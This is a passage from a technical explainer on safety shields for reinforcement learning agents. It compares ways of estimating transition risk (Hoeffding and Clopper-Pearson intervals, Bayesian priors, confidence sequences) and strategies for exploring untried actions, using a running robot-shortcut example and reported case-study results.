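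The same approach works for unknowns that vary from place to place, such as the slope of the track. The designer must assume a limit on how fast the slope's effect changes with distance. A measurement from 100 m away still gives a bound, but a weaker one than a nearby measurement. The agent has to choose between relying on the nearest measurements and averaging many to reduce noise.

### What the train and three other simulations showed

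Feng and colleagues tested their method in four case studies, one of them in two versions, with three random seeds each. One train shuttles over a hill of unknown slope, and another faces a new track in every episode. A robot has to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft has to avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the collision-avoidance rules. In each case, they compared an adaptive shield with a shield whose bounds never change and with no shield. All the agents could see the inferred bounds, so they had the same information.

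| Case study | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with adaptive bounds | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

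Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The fixed bounds reduced the reward considerably, and the adaptive bounds recovered most of the loss.

The robot is the clearest case. It loses 0.1 points per step, so a return of −5.0 means it wandered for the full 50 steps without crossing. It could never be certain enough of the bridge's position with fixed bounds, but with adaptive bounds it learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

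In the aircraft study, the safety budget is one in ten million per episode. Two independent signals can indicate that the intruder follows the rules, and each is wrong about a rule-breaker once in 10,000 times. One signal is not enough to meet the budget, but the chance that both are wrong is one in 100 million, which is within it. When both signals indicate that the intruder follows the rules, the aircraft can avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre.

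The absence of crashes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulators were built to fit the shield's assumptions. Under those assumptions, the theorem already limits the chance of any crash during the aircraft's training, which lasted about 10,000 episodes, to about 0.1%. The experiments show that the method works as designed and that adaptive bounds are useful, but not that a real railway would satisfy the same assumptions.

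When Feng and colleagues raised the budget to 10% per episode, the train with noisy sensors crashed 124 times in training, more often than with no shield. This was still within the theorem's bound, since 10% of at least 4,000 episodes is at least 400 crashes.

The shield adds less than 15% to training time, and most of the work comes before training. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which a theorem prover completed 27 with little or no help. According to the paper, an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. But someone must first write correct equations of motion, which isn't possible for many environments.

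### Shields from existing logs

Where there are no equations, logs can supply probabilities for the actions that people or machines have already tried. Galesloot and colleagues combine logs with two other kinds of knowledge, the transition graph and a list of which states are unsafe and which are goals. They estimate each transition probability from the logs and put an interval around it. For an action that appears N times, the margin on either side is

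margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the chance of error allowed for that one transition. In their experiments, the chances for all transitions add up to 10%, so the intervals contain the true model with a probability of at least 90%. They then compute a robust shield from the resulting interval MDP.

The junction has three possible transitions, so δ is 0.1 / 3. Suppose the logs show a fall in 1% of crossings, and ignore the prior that the paper adds to its estimates. After 100 crossings, the margin is 14 percentage points, so the worst-case risk is 15% and the shield blocks the shortcut. To certify the shortcut at 5%, the margin must shrink to 4 points, which takes about 1,280 crossings. By then the robots in the logs have fallen about 13 times. In a model with 1,000 transitions, the same margin takes about 3,100 crossings, because each transition gets a smaller share of the 10%.

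With a probability of at least 90%, every action that passes the test keeps the risk within the threshold from that state onwards. This guarantee doesn't cover states where no action passes and the shield falls back on the least risky actions.

Galesloot and colleagues added their shield to SPIBB and DUIPI, two existing methods for improving a policy from a fixed dataset. SPIBB copies the old policy wherever there is little data, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. Here the old policies were partly random, so the shielded version of SPIBB also removes the blocked actions from the old policy. DUIPI penalizes actions whose value is uncertain.

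The benchmarks were a set of randomly generated MDPs, the boat above the waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward over all runs and over the ten worst runs. The shielded methods did better on both measures when data were scarce, but the difference mostly disappeared with large datasets. In Pacman, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average reward than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size.

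With little data on the slippery grid, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agents reached the goal, but the shielded agents stayed out of the holes while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions. Staying safe without reaching the goal is probably the best one can expect from a cautious shield with so little data.

The paper infers safety from rewards, so its evidence on safety is indirect. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward in these benchmarks, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes enter one. A positive average doesn't rule this out, because rewards from other states can outweigh the negative ones.

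In some benchmarks, the reward of the shielded version of the old policy fell as the dataset grew. Most benchmarks set the threshold at a 20% risk, and when the intervals were wide, an action had to be much safer than that to pass the worst-case test. As the intervals narrowed, riskier actions passed too, and a policy that chose partly at random took them. Galesloot and colleagues found it hard to choose one threshold that suited both small and large datasets. An agent that keeps collecting data, as in the work of Brorholt and colleagues, has to handle both sizes as its dataset grows.

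## Estimating the model and its uncertainty during exploration

The shield uses counts from old logs or from the agent's own exploration. For each state s and action a, N is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, and k is how many of those times led to a particular next state. In an MDP, each crossing of the shortcut is like another toss of the same biased coin. An estimator turns the counts into a probability or an interval for every transition in the graph, and the shield computation then runs on the resulting MDP or interval MDP.

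### One number per transition

The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, k/N. But after a single crossing without a fall, this puts the risk of the shortcut at zero. Smoothing avoids the problem by adding imaginary observations. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use

smoothed estimate = (k + w − 1) / (N + m × (w − 1))

where m is the number of possible next states and w sets the amount of smoothing. With w = 1, this is just the observed frequency. Their experiments, and later those of Brorholt and colleagues, use w = 10, which amounts to nine imaginary observations of every outcome. The estimated risk of the shortcut then starts at 9/18, or 50%, and if the robot never falls, it drops to 5% after 162 crossings.

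Smoothing is less cautious when only a small share of an action's possible outcomes are unsafe. If an action has 20 possible outcomes and only one is a fall, the same formula puts the risk at 1/20, or 5%, before the first try. A shield that allows a risk of up to 5% would then permit the action even though it has never been tested.

A single number also doesn't show how much data it is based on. Two falls in 40 crossings and 200 falls in 4,000 both give a frequency of 5%, but the true risk could easily be 10% in the first case and almost certainly isn't in the second. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level with small or moderate amounts of data, even though the agents earned high rewards.

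### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to set the margin on either side of a logged frequency. The margin is √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ), where δ is the acceptable chance of error and N is, in this case, the number of crossings. Suppose the operators want 99% confidence, so δ is 0.01, and the robot never falls. The observed frequency of falls stays at zero, so a robust shield with an allowed risk of 5% permits the shortcut once the margin has shrunk to 0.05, which takes 1,060 crossings.

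Most of those crossings are unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each outcome counts as 0 or 1, so it gives the same margin at a frequency of zero as at 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, rely on the exact distribution of the number of falls. Their bounds are quantiles of the beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for unknown probabilities:

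lower bound = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1)

upper bound = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k)

The lower bound is 0 if k = 0, and the upper bound is 1 if k = N. In plainer terms, the upper bound is the risk at which the robot would have only a δ/2 chance of falling as rarely as it did. With no falls, that chance is (1 − p)^N for a risk of p, so

upper bound = 1 − (δ/2)^(1/N)

The Clopper-Pearson bound reaches 5% after 104 crossings without a fall, about a tenth of the number Hoeffding's inequality requires. The advantage grows as the allowed risk gets smaller. For an allowed risk of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,492 crossings without a fall, and Clopper-Pearson requires 528.

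One fall raises the number of crossings needed under Clopper-Pearson from 104 to 146. A fall is likely even on a shortcut with a true risk of 1%, which has only a 35% chance of getting through 104 crossings without one.

The designer must divide δ among all the transitions the shield relies on, as in the work of Galesloot and colleagues. With 1,000 transitions, each gets an error probability of 0.00001, and the shortcut needs 2,442 crossings without a fall under Hoeffding or 238 under Clopper-Pearson. Dividing the half-width by 1,000 instead would make the intervals far too narrow.

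| Method (99% two-sided) | No falls | One fall | No falls, error divided over 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,060 | 1,100 | 2,442 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 104 | 146 | 238 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 103 | 145 | 237 |

*Crossings needed to certify a risk of at most 5%.*

Dividing δ among a thousand times as many transitions only about doubles the number of crossings needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. A designer who doesn't know the transition graph has to divide δ among every conceivable transition, which means 4 million transitions for 1,000 states and four actions. Even then, Clopper-Pearson needs only 400 crossings. The designer also has to show that the graph includes every outcome. Given a minimum transition probability, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by adding up the lower bounds of the outcomes seen so far. Once the sum exceeds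 1 minus that minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome.

Suilen et al. and Brorholt et al. centre their Hoeffding intervals on the smoothed estimate. With w = 10, this raises the figure for the shortcut from 1,060 to 1,393. Hoeffding's inequality strictly covers only intervals centred on the observed frequency. For a rare fall at the junction, the shift errs on the side of safety because it moves the estimate up towards 50%.

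Better statistics are an easy way to reduce the number of samples needed. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) call the statistical methods in leading tools for analysing MDPs from samples "quite naive". They propose tighter inequalities and ways to exploit what is already known about the MDP.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the risk, and uses the counts to update it to a posterior. The usual prior for an action with several outcomes is a Dirichlet distribution, which with two outcomes is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After k falls in N crossings, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + N − k), so a and b act like counts of falls and safe crossings added before any data are collected.

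The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the robot never falls, the upper end of the 99% posterior interval drops to 5% after 103 crossings, one fewer than with Clopper-Pearson.

The numbers are nearly the same, but they mean different things. Clopper-Pearson guarantees coverage, meaning that whatever the true risk is, at least 99% of the datasets the robot might collect give an interval containing it. The posterior instead gives the probability that a particular shortcut is safe given the data, but only if the prior is right.

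Suppose a company has 10,000 shortcuts, of which 9,900 have a 6% risk of a fall per crossing and 100 have no risk. Robots cross each one 104 times, and the shield allows the shortcuts where no robot fell. All 100 risk-free shortcuts pass. A shortcut with a 6% risk passes only 0.16% of the time, well below the nominal error rate of the Clopper-Pearson interval. But there are 9,900 of them, so about 16 pass. About 14% of the allowed shortcuts therefore exceed the 5% limit, even though every interval had its nominal coverage.

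The uniform prior does no better here because it is wrong about this company. An estimator that started from the true mix of shortcuts would need 160 crossings without a fall to bring the probability of a 6% risk below 0.5%. A prior is useful when designers know how common dangerous actions are, but a coverage guarantee is safer when they don't because it doesn't depend on that knowledge.

### A prior that opens the shield too early

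Suppose the engineers use logs from another robot with better grip to choose the prior Beta(1, 99), which has an average risk of 1%. The upper end of the posterior interval then drops to 5% after only five crossings without a fall. If this robot's true risk is 20%, it has a 33% chance of making those five crossings without falling, and the shield would then allow a shortcut with four times the permitted risk.

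At least the first fall would almost certainly make the shield block the shortcut again. A stronger prior, such as Beta(10, 990), is worse. It has the same 1% average but counts as much as about 1,000 crossings, so the shield would allow the shortcut before the robot had crossed it once. At a true risk of 20%, the robot would typically fall about 30 times before the shield blocked the shortcut.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, tested an agent with a prior that was wrong in this direction. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts, but its safety check uses only their average. After the agent tries an action once, the counting rule gives probability 1 to the outcome it saw, so one safe crossing of the shortcut would reduce the shortcut's estimated risk to zero.

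The agent looks several steps ahead and assumes that after its next action it will take the riskiest actions available. It then rejects any next action whose estimated risk under this assumption reaches a set threshold. In states it has rarely visited, it must also choose from the few actions with the lowest estimated risk. As visits accumulate, it may choose from more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

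In one experiment, a robot had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells on a slippery 20 × 20 grid. It moved where it intended 85% of the time and otherwise slid to a random neighbouring cell, but it started with the prior that it never slipped. Even so, it never entered an unsafe cell in 500 training episodes with the safety check, whereas 36% of episodes ended in one without the check. The look-ahead probably made up for the bad prior, because an agent that assumes it might steer into any unsafe cell within reach will stay away from those cells even if it doesn't expect to slip.

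The result depends on settings chosen for this grid. Hasanbeig and colleagues set the threshold at 82%, close to the 85% chance of moving as intended, and let the robot see two cells ahead, close to the width of the gap at the bridge. They write that both settings should be conservative in an unknown environment. In a Pacman game with over 80,000 states, ghosts still caught the agent in 10.8% of 20,000 training episodes (more than 2,000), compared with 52.7% without the check. The paper's proofs concern the policy the agent eventually learns and don't limit the number of violations during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2026 paper, which shares an author with this one, uses Clopper-Pearson intervals instead of averages, so its shields provide such a limit at a chosen confidence level.

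### Data that contradict the prior

An ordinary Bayesian update gives the prior the same weight whether or not the data fit it. Suilen and colleagues adapt a method called linearly updating intervals, which gives the prior less weight when the data contradict it. Each transition starts with a prior interval for its probability and two prior strengths, a smaller and a larger one, measured in imaginary observations. After N tries with k occurrences of the outcome, each end of the interval moves according to

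new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the larger strength if the data agree with the prior and the smaller one if they conflict. The data conflict with the lower bounds if any outcome of the action occurred less often than its own lower bound, and with the upper bounds if any outcome occurred more often than its own upper bound. After each update, both strengths grow by N.

Suppose the shortcut had a third outcome, in which the robot slides back to the junction. The prior intervals are 1–3% for a fall, 50–90% for reaching the goal and 10–40% for sliding back, with strengths of 10 and 100. In 50 crossings, the robot falls 10 times, reaches the goal 30 times and slides back 10 times. No outcome's observed frequency is below its prior lower bound, so the lower bound for a fall is updated with the larger strength and rises to (100 × 0.01 + 10) / 150, or 7.3%. But the robot fell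 in 20% of crossings, which is above the prior upper bound of 3%, so the upper bound is updated with the smaller strength and rises to (10 × 0.03 + 10) / 60, or 17.2%. The conflict between the prior and the data has widened the interval for a fall from 2 percentage points to almost 10.

This widening can't happen if the shortcut has its usual two outcomes and their prior intervals mirror each other. More falls than expected then also mean fewer arrivals than expected, so both bounds switch to the smaller strength. With the same prior for a fall and 10 falls in 50 crossings, the new interval runs from 16.8% to 17.2%. It has moved in the right direction but is implausibly narrow. The 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data runs from about 8% to 38%.

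The method does not guarantee coverage for a finite amount of data. Its intervals shrink roughly as 1/N, but the chance variation in a frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough data the intervals become too narrow. Suilen and colleagues' default prior runs from 0.01% to 99.99%, with strengths of 5 and 10. If an action has two outcomes and the true probability of one is 30%, its interval after a single batch of 10,000 tries is 0.1 percentage points wide and contains the true value only about one time in ten. The error is small by then, and the intervals converge to the true value in the long run. At the junction, the default prior opens the shield after 95 crossings without a fall, slightly earlier than Clopper-Pearson does, but the two figures are this close only because of the strengths chosen, which is a coincidence.

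The method is most useful when the environment changes. Suppose the robot has fallen 100 times in 10,000 crossings, and then ice raises the risk to 40%. After 40 falls in the next 100 crossings, the Hoeffding upper bound on the pooled data is only 3%, so the shield still allows the robot to cross. Linearly updating intervals have the same problem, with an upper bound of about 1.5%, unless the designer caps the strengths. If the prior counts for at most 100 observations, the upper bound rises to about 20%.

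Suilen and colleagues tested such caps on a chain of 30 states. Partway through learning, they swapped the success probabilities of two actions, 95% and 5%, so that the best action became the worst. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and they recovered faster with lower caps. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee these intervals provide is meaningless once the probabilities change.

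### Looking at the data more than once

The Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson guarantees assume that the designer fixes the sample size N before seeing any results. An exploring agent breaks this assumption because it recomputes the shield repeatedly and lets past results determine what it tries next.

Suppose a shortcut has a true fall risk just above 5%, and the shield recomputes its 99% Clopper-Pearson interval after every crossing. The shield opens the shortcut if the robot has no falls after 104 crossings, at most one after 146, at most two after 182, and so on. Each of these events has a probability of at most 0.5%, but any one of them is enough to open the shortcut, and the chance that at least one of the first three happens is already about 1%. Later checks increase this chance further. If the agent samples forever, an interval that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N will miss the true value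 at some point with probability 1.

Choosing what to sample also distorts the estimates. Suppose a robot abandons a shortcut after its first fall. If the true risk of falling is 40% per crossing, the observed frequency of falls when it stops is 61% on average. In 40% of cases, the robot falls on its first crossing, records a risk of 100%, and never collects the data that would correct this.

The robot can't change the outcomes of its crossings, but it decides when to stop crossing based on the outcomes it has seen. Its interval is therefore trustworthy only if the method is valid for every possible number of crossings at once.

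One way to achieve this is an error schedule, which gives each look at the data its own share of δ. For example, look j can get δ / (j × (j + 1)), since these shares add up to δ over infinitely many looks. If the shield recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval after every 100 crossings and the robot never falls, it allows the shortcut at the second look, after 200 crossings. If it recomputes after every crossing, there are many more looks, so the later ones get much smaller shares of δ, and the shield doesn't allow the shortcut until after 330 crossings.

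The schedule has to be set by the number of crossings of the shortcut. If the shield updates every 1,000 episodes, the number of crossings at each update depends on earlier results, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The designer can instead recompute each action's interval only when that action's count reaches a preset value, and use the latest interval at every update. The safety budget of Feng and colleagues works similarly, because each new bound on the train's brakes uses up part of a fixed total.

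### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each N, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary intervals by whether "for all N" falls inside or outside the probability statement. Ordinary intervals have a 99% probability of being right at each N considered separately, whereas a confidence sequence has a 99% probability of being right at every N simultaneously.

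Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to being right with 99% probability at whatever moment the experimenter stops, for whatever reason. For an outcome counted as 0 or 1, one of their formulas gives

half-width = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(2N) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/δ)) / N )

The derivation divides time into periods, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and gives each period its own share of δ. There are far fewer periods than observations, so the ln ln(2N) term stays small. It is about 2 at a thousand observations and still below 3 at a million. At the junction, the half-width reaches 5% after about 2,060 crossings, roughly twice the Hoeffding figure, but the bound holds however often the agent checks the data.

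Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity matters, since other constructions are tighter. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) covers outcomes that fall into several categories, as transitions do, and builds its confidence sequence from a Dirichlet prior. It compares how well each candidate value predicted the data with how well the prior did on average, and discards the value once the prior has done better by a factor of 1/δ. With a uniform prior and no falls, a risk of p drops out when

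(N + 1) × (1 − p)^N ≤ δ

This certifies the shortcut after 193 crossings, compared with 104 for a single Clopper-Pearson test.

The prior affects only the width of the confidence sequence's intervals, and their coverage holds whatever the true risk is. With the engineers' overconfident prior, Beta(1, 99), the confidence sequence certifies the shortcut after 104 crossings without a fall, whereas the ordinary posterior did so after five. If the true risk is 20%, the confidence sequence has at most a 1% chance of ever certifying the shortcut. Designers can therefore use their beliefs about an action to reduce the number of crossings needed without making safety depend on those beliefs.

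Not every shield has an error guarantee that holds across repeated updates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't need one, because they draw a set number of samples for every action from a simulator before computing the shield. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield during training, but their Hoeffding estimator divides a 10% error probability over the transitions and not over the updates, so its 90% guarantee doesn't cover the whole of training. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies confidence sequences to the analysis of MDPs from samples. In an adaptive shield, these would extend the guarantee to all of training, but they would also keep rarely tried actions blocked for longer.

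## Deciding what to do about actions that have never been tried

A confidence sequence, like any other estimator, needs data on the shortcut to narrow its interval. A robust shield blocks the shortcut while the interval is wide, so the robot never collects that data and the shortcut stays blocked. At the junction, a method that needs 104 crossings is therefore no more useful than one that needs 1,060.

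All three estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare converge to the true probabilities if the number of visits to every transition grows without limit. For the shield to converge, the agent only has to keep trying the state-action pairs that a shield computed from the true probabilities would allow. But a robust shield stops the agent from trying some of these pairs at all, so it violates this condition.

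The same thing happens in larger MDPs. Before there are any data, the worst case for an action is that it almost always leads to its most dangerous listed outcome. The first robust shield therefore allows only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow, assuming its horizon is long enough to show every route into danger. If the agent starts in a state where a zero-risk shield can keep it safe, the allowed actions lead only to other such states. The agent learns how often it reaches each of these states, but it learns nothing about the blocked actions or the states reachable only through them. If the estimator treats each state-action pair separately and the agent always obeys the shield, the first shield never changes.

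### Shields that open fully, partly or never

At the junction, the shield never allows untried actions, partly because the detour is available. If there were no detour and only two unfamiliar paths, A and B, neither would pass the robust test, so the shield would fall back on the least risky actions. With no data, the two paths would look equally risky, so the shield would allow both. The robot would then start collecting data, and some of its attempts would end in falls.

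A shield that starts this way can still start blocking actions too early. Suppose that before the first update the robot takes path A 200 times with two falls, and path B 50 times with none. The 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is below 5% for A and about 10% for B. The shield now has one action that passes, so it allows A and blocks B. The robot will then never make the further crossings that could show B is safer.

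Brorholt and colleagues saw this in a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it on that route because less explored states had wider intervals. As a result, robust shields did not always produce safer final policies than optimistic ones. In another simulation, an ant had to get past a predator. With robust interval estimates, the ant reached its goal along a few narrow paths, whereas a shield computed from the true probabilities let it roam more widely. With smoothed single estimates, the ant hardly left its starting area, even though 5% of its choices were random and ignored the shield.

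Several features of the environment affect how far a shield opens:

- **Distance from danger.** If every listed outcome of an action is safe, the action passes the robust test without any data. In a wide corridor most actions are like this, but on a slippery ledge few are.
- **Safe alternatives.** A state with one certified action gives the shield no reason to allow the others. In a state with none, the fallback forces some exploration.
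- **Chance.** An agent that sometimes slips ends up in states it didn't choose and collects data there.
- **Rewards along the way.** Even if the shield allows an action, the learner may have no reason to take it.

Rewards can affect which actions the robot tests. Suppose the shortcut consists of two ledges with a rest area between them, from which the robot can safely walk home. Even if the robot collects enough data for the shield to certify the first ledge and allow it, crossing that ledge and walking home earns less than the detour. The robot therefore goes back to the detour and leaves the second ledge untested.

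*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that an agent trained behind a sufficiently permissive shield can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot whose shield permanently blocks the best safe route, because that shield isn't permissive enough.

### Learning about an action without taking it

The easiest option is to learn about the shortcut from a similar action. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground. The paper's agent receives a list of analogies. Each analogy matches the outcomes of two actions and gives an upper limit on how much their probabilities differ, summed over all outcomes.

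Suppose engineers build a copy of the shortcut on a padded floor, and they know that the distance is at most 0.04. Since each crossing has only two outcomes, the fall probabilities on the copy and the real shortcut differ by at most 2 percentage points. To certify that the real shortcut's fall risk is at most 5%, the robot has to certify that the copy's is at most 3%, which takes 174 crossings without a fall at 99% confidence. If the distance could be as large as 0.1, no amount of practice on the copy would be enough, because the real risk could be 5 points higher than the copy's.

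The analogies have to cover enough untried actions for the agent to keep expanding its certified set. Roderick and colleagues assume that whenever an action just outside the set is actually safe, there is some route back on which the agent can find a close match inside the set for every uncertified step. Without this assumption, they write, the agent might at some point become unable to expand the set, and then act suboptimally forever. The matches also have to be very close. If the smallest possible transition probability is 1%, the distance can be at most 0.0025. Roderick and colleagues require this because they want the agent never to take a dangerous action, however long it runs, so it has to rule out bad outcomes completely. Methods that assume smoothness get their analogies from the distance between states instead of from a list.

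A simulator is also a kind of analogy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a nominal model plus a bound on how far reality can differ from it. A million simulated crossings can estimate the simulated risk almost exactly, but they don't reduce the gap to reality. If the simulated risk is 1% and the gap is at most 3 points, the real risk is at most 4%, and the shield can allow the shortcut. If nobody can bound the gap, the simulated crossings can't show whether the real shortcut is safe.

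In a supervised trial, the robot crosses the real shortcut while a person holds a safety line. The 104 crossings take staff time and include some harmless falls. The operators also have to check that the line doesn't help the robot balance, because they are certifying it to cross without one.

### Testing an action and backing out

An agent can also try part of an action while it is still able to return. Moldovan and Abbeel first compute the best policy for returning, then look for the most informative exploration policy that still lets the agent return with the required probability. In one of their grid worlds, a robot can move east towards squares it knows little about. The height of one neighbouring square is unknown, and one of its five possible heights would block the way back, so the robot would have a 0.8 probability of being able to return. If the operators require certainty, the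 robot stays where it is, but if they set the required probability low enough, it moves east, where it can learn much more.

Like the train's backup policy, this helps only if the agent notices danger early enough to turn back, which the robot can't do on the shortcut.

### Letting the agent take the risk

If there is nothing similar to learn from and no way back, somebody or something has to cross the shortcut to find out how risky it is. An optimistic shield allows this until the data show that the risk is above the limit, here 5%. With 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals, a shortcut that always causes a fall is blocked after two falls, because two falls in two crossings put the lower bound at 7%. A shortcut with a 30% risk typically causes about four falls before it is blocked. One with a 10% risk causes about 18, because it takes around 180 crossings to distinguish 10% from 5%. These numbers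 are modest for a single action, but they add up over every dangerous action the agent tries, so a building with 1,000 shortcuts that always cause a fall would lead to 2,000 falls.

Brorholt and colleagues also let the agent ignore the shield in a small share of its choices. If 5% of the robot's choices at the junction are random, split equally between the detour and the shortcut, it tries the shortcut once in 40 visits on average, so 104 tries take about 4,160 visits. The robot can expect about one fall in those tries if the true risk is 1%, and about 31 if the risk is 30%. One fall raises the number of tries needed from 104 to 146, which takes about 5,840 visits.

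Exploring by random choice is much slower when the agent needs several such choices in a row. In the example with two ledges, the robot needs one random choice at the junction to reach the second ledge and another to step onto it. Both choices occur once in 1,600 visits, so 104 tries take 166,400 visits.

Most of the 31 falls are avoidable. At a risk of 30%, the robot will typically have fallen about four times in its first 14 tries, which already puts the lower end of the 99% interval above 5%, so it could stop there. But Brorholt and colleagues draw random actions from the full list throughout training, so their agent keeps trying actions that the data have already shown to be too dangerous. It would be better to let random choices override a block only while the lower end of the interval is below the allowed risk. This amounts to screening random steps with an optimistic shield and all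 other steps with a robust one. If this rule blocks the shortcut by mistake, the robot loses some reward but doesn't fall.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related idea without a shield. It trains a separate policy only to collect data. This policy maximizes an optimistic estimate of reward, based on the data so far, and uses an optimistic lower bound on cost to assess safety, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep it from trying an action.

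### When random exploration is acceptable

Once the robot has randomly chosen the shortcut, nothing limits its risk on that crossing. But before the choice, its chance of falling is at most 2.5%, even if the shortcut always causes a fall. If the operators only care about the average risk per trip, random exploration at this one junction stays within their 5% limit.

The small chance adds up over a long run. If the robot passes 100 such junctions, it has a 92% probability of taking at least one blocked shortcut. Random exploration is easiest to justify when a run contains few dangerous choices, a failure does little damage, and a reset restores the system. If every fall destroys a robot, 31 falls are hard to justify for a slightly quicker route. Operators can also exclude actions from the random choices, such as any with an irreparable outcome on the transition graph.

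A known safe policy makes it possible to turn the average into a guarantee. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, consider mixtures that follow the safe policy most of the time and the best safe policy, which is still unknown, the rest of the time. Let ξ be the slack, the amount by which the known policy is safer than required, and let w be the most by which the pessimistic estimate for the other policy can fall short of the truth. If the agent already knows the safe policy's risk exactly, a mixture is certain to pass the pessimistic test when

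share of the other policy ≤ ξ / (ξ + w)

At the junction the detour never causes a fall, so ξ is 0.05. Suppose the shortcut is the better policy and meets the limit. Before the first crossing, w is 1 and the shortcut's share of the mixture is 4.8%. The share rises to 25% when w has shrunk to 0.15, and to 50% when w is 0.05. The proof uses this mixture to show that the agent always has an acceptable policy to choose, but the algorithm never computes it. The formula also shows how such a method gradually permits more use of the shortcut instead of waiting for 104 crossings.

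The agent has to run the safe policy by itself only while it is unsure how safe that policy is, and the number of these runs grows with the logarithm of the total number of runs. The main part of the regret bound is proportional to 1/ξ, where ξ is the slack, so halving the slack doubles that part. Nobody knows whether this factor is avoidable. With no slack, the permitted share is zero and the agent can again run only the safe policy.

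### Choosing the most informative safe action

A shield that allows more actions as it gets more data doesn't by itself make the agent collect that data. Feng and colleagues say they don't guarantee when an informative observation will become available. Other methods choose which data to collect. For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo have the learner play the safe action on which the remaining candidate functions disagree most, until only one candidate is left.

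In an MDP, an agent learns nothing it needs from most safe actions, so Roderick and colleagues direct exploration towards the goal. Their agent plans the route that would be best if every uncertain probability turned out favourably, and identifies the steps on it that it cannot yet certify as safe. It then tries only the safe actions that are analogous to those steps or to the steps needed to return from them. In a grid world and a platform game, agents that explored at random without a safety check entered an average of 915 and 768 unsafe states respectively, while agents that took only certified actions entered none. The goal-directed agent also took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe agents.

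Some methods separate exploration from the task. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), the agent first explores without a reward, starting from a baseline policy that is safe by some margin, so that it can later plan for any reward the designer chooses. In *ActSafe* (2024), an agent learning to swing up a pendulum explored about as widely as one with no safety constraint, but stayed within the safety limits. A version that planned with its average model and ignored the uncertainty lacked this protection.

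Wendl and colleagues object that an agent that explores before pursuing reward can perform arbitrarily badly while exploring. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following a backup policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the backup policy takes over. The agent plans in a learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the backup policy would take over. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain.

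Part of the bonus is meant to expand the set of policies that the agent can certify. For example, a bonus for uncertainty gives the robot with two ledges a reason to walk to the rest area and study the second ledge, even though the trip earns less than the detour. Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode meets the limit on expected cost, and that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. They assume smooth dynamics with known constants and a backup policy that is safe from the start.

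In another test, SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. The backup policy came from a simulator. Across five training runs, the car's final reward was about twice the backup policy's, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. A limit on expected cost still allows some collisions, however.

A bonus makes the crossing more attractive, but it can't get the robot across the original shortcut because the safety check still uses the pessimistic estimate.

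## Recomputing the shield as the model improves

The robot's data on the shortcut change nothing until the shield is recomputed, whether they come from random crossings, a padded copy or a supervised trial. One computation before training can be enough when there is a simulator to sample from, as in the work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Brorholt and colleagues recompute the shield throughout training because they assume that the agent can only start from its initial state and that its accidents matter from the first episode.

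### The loop

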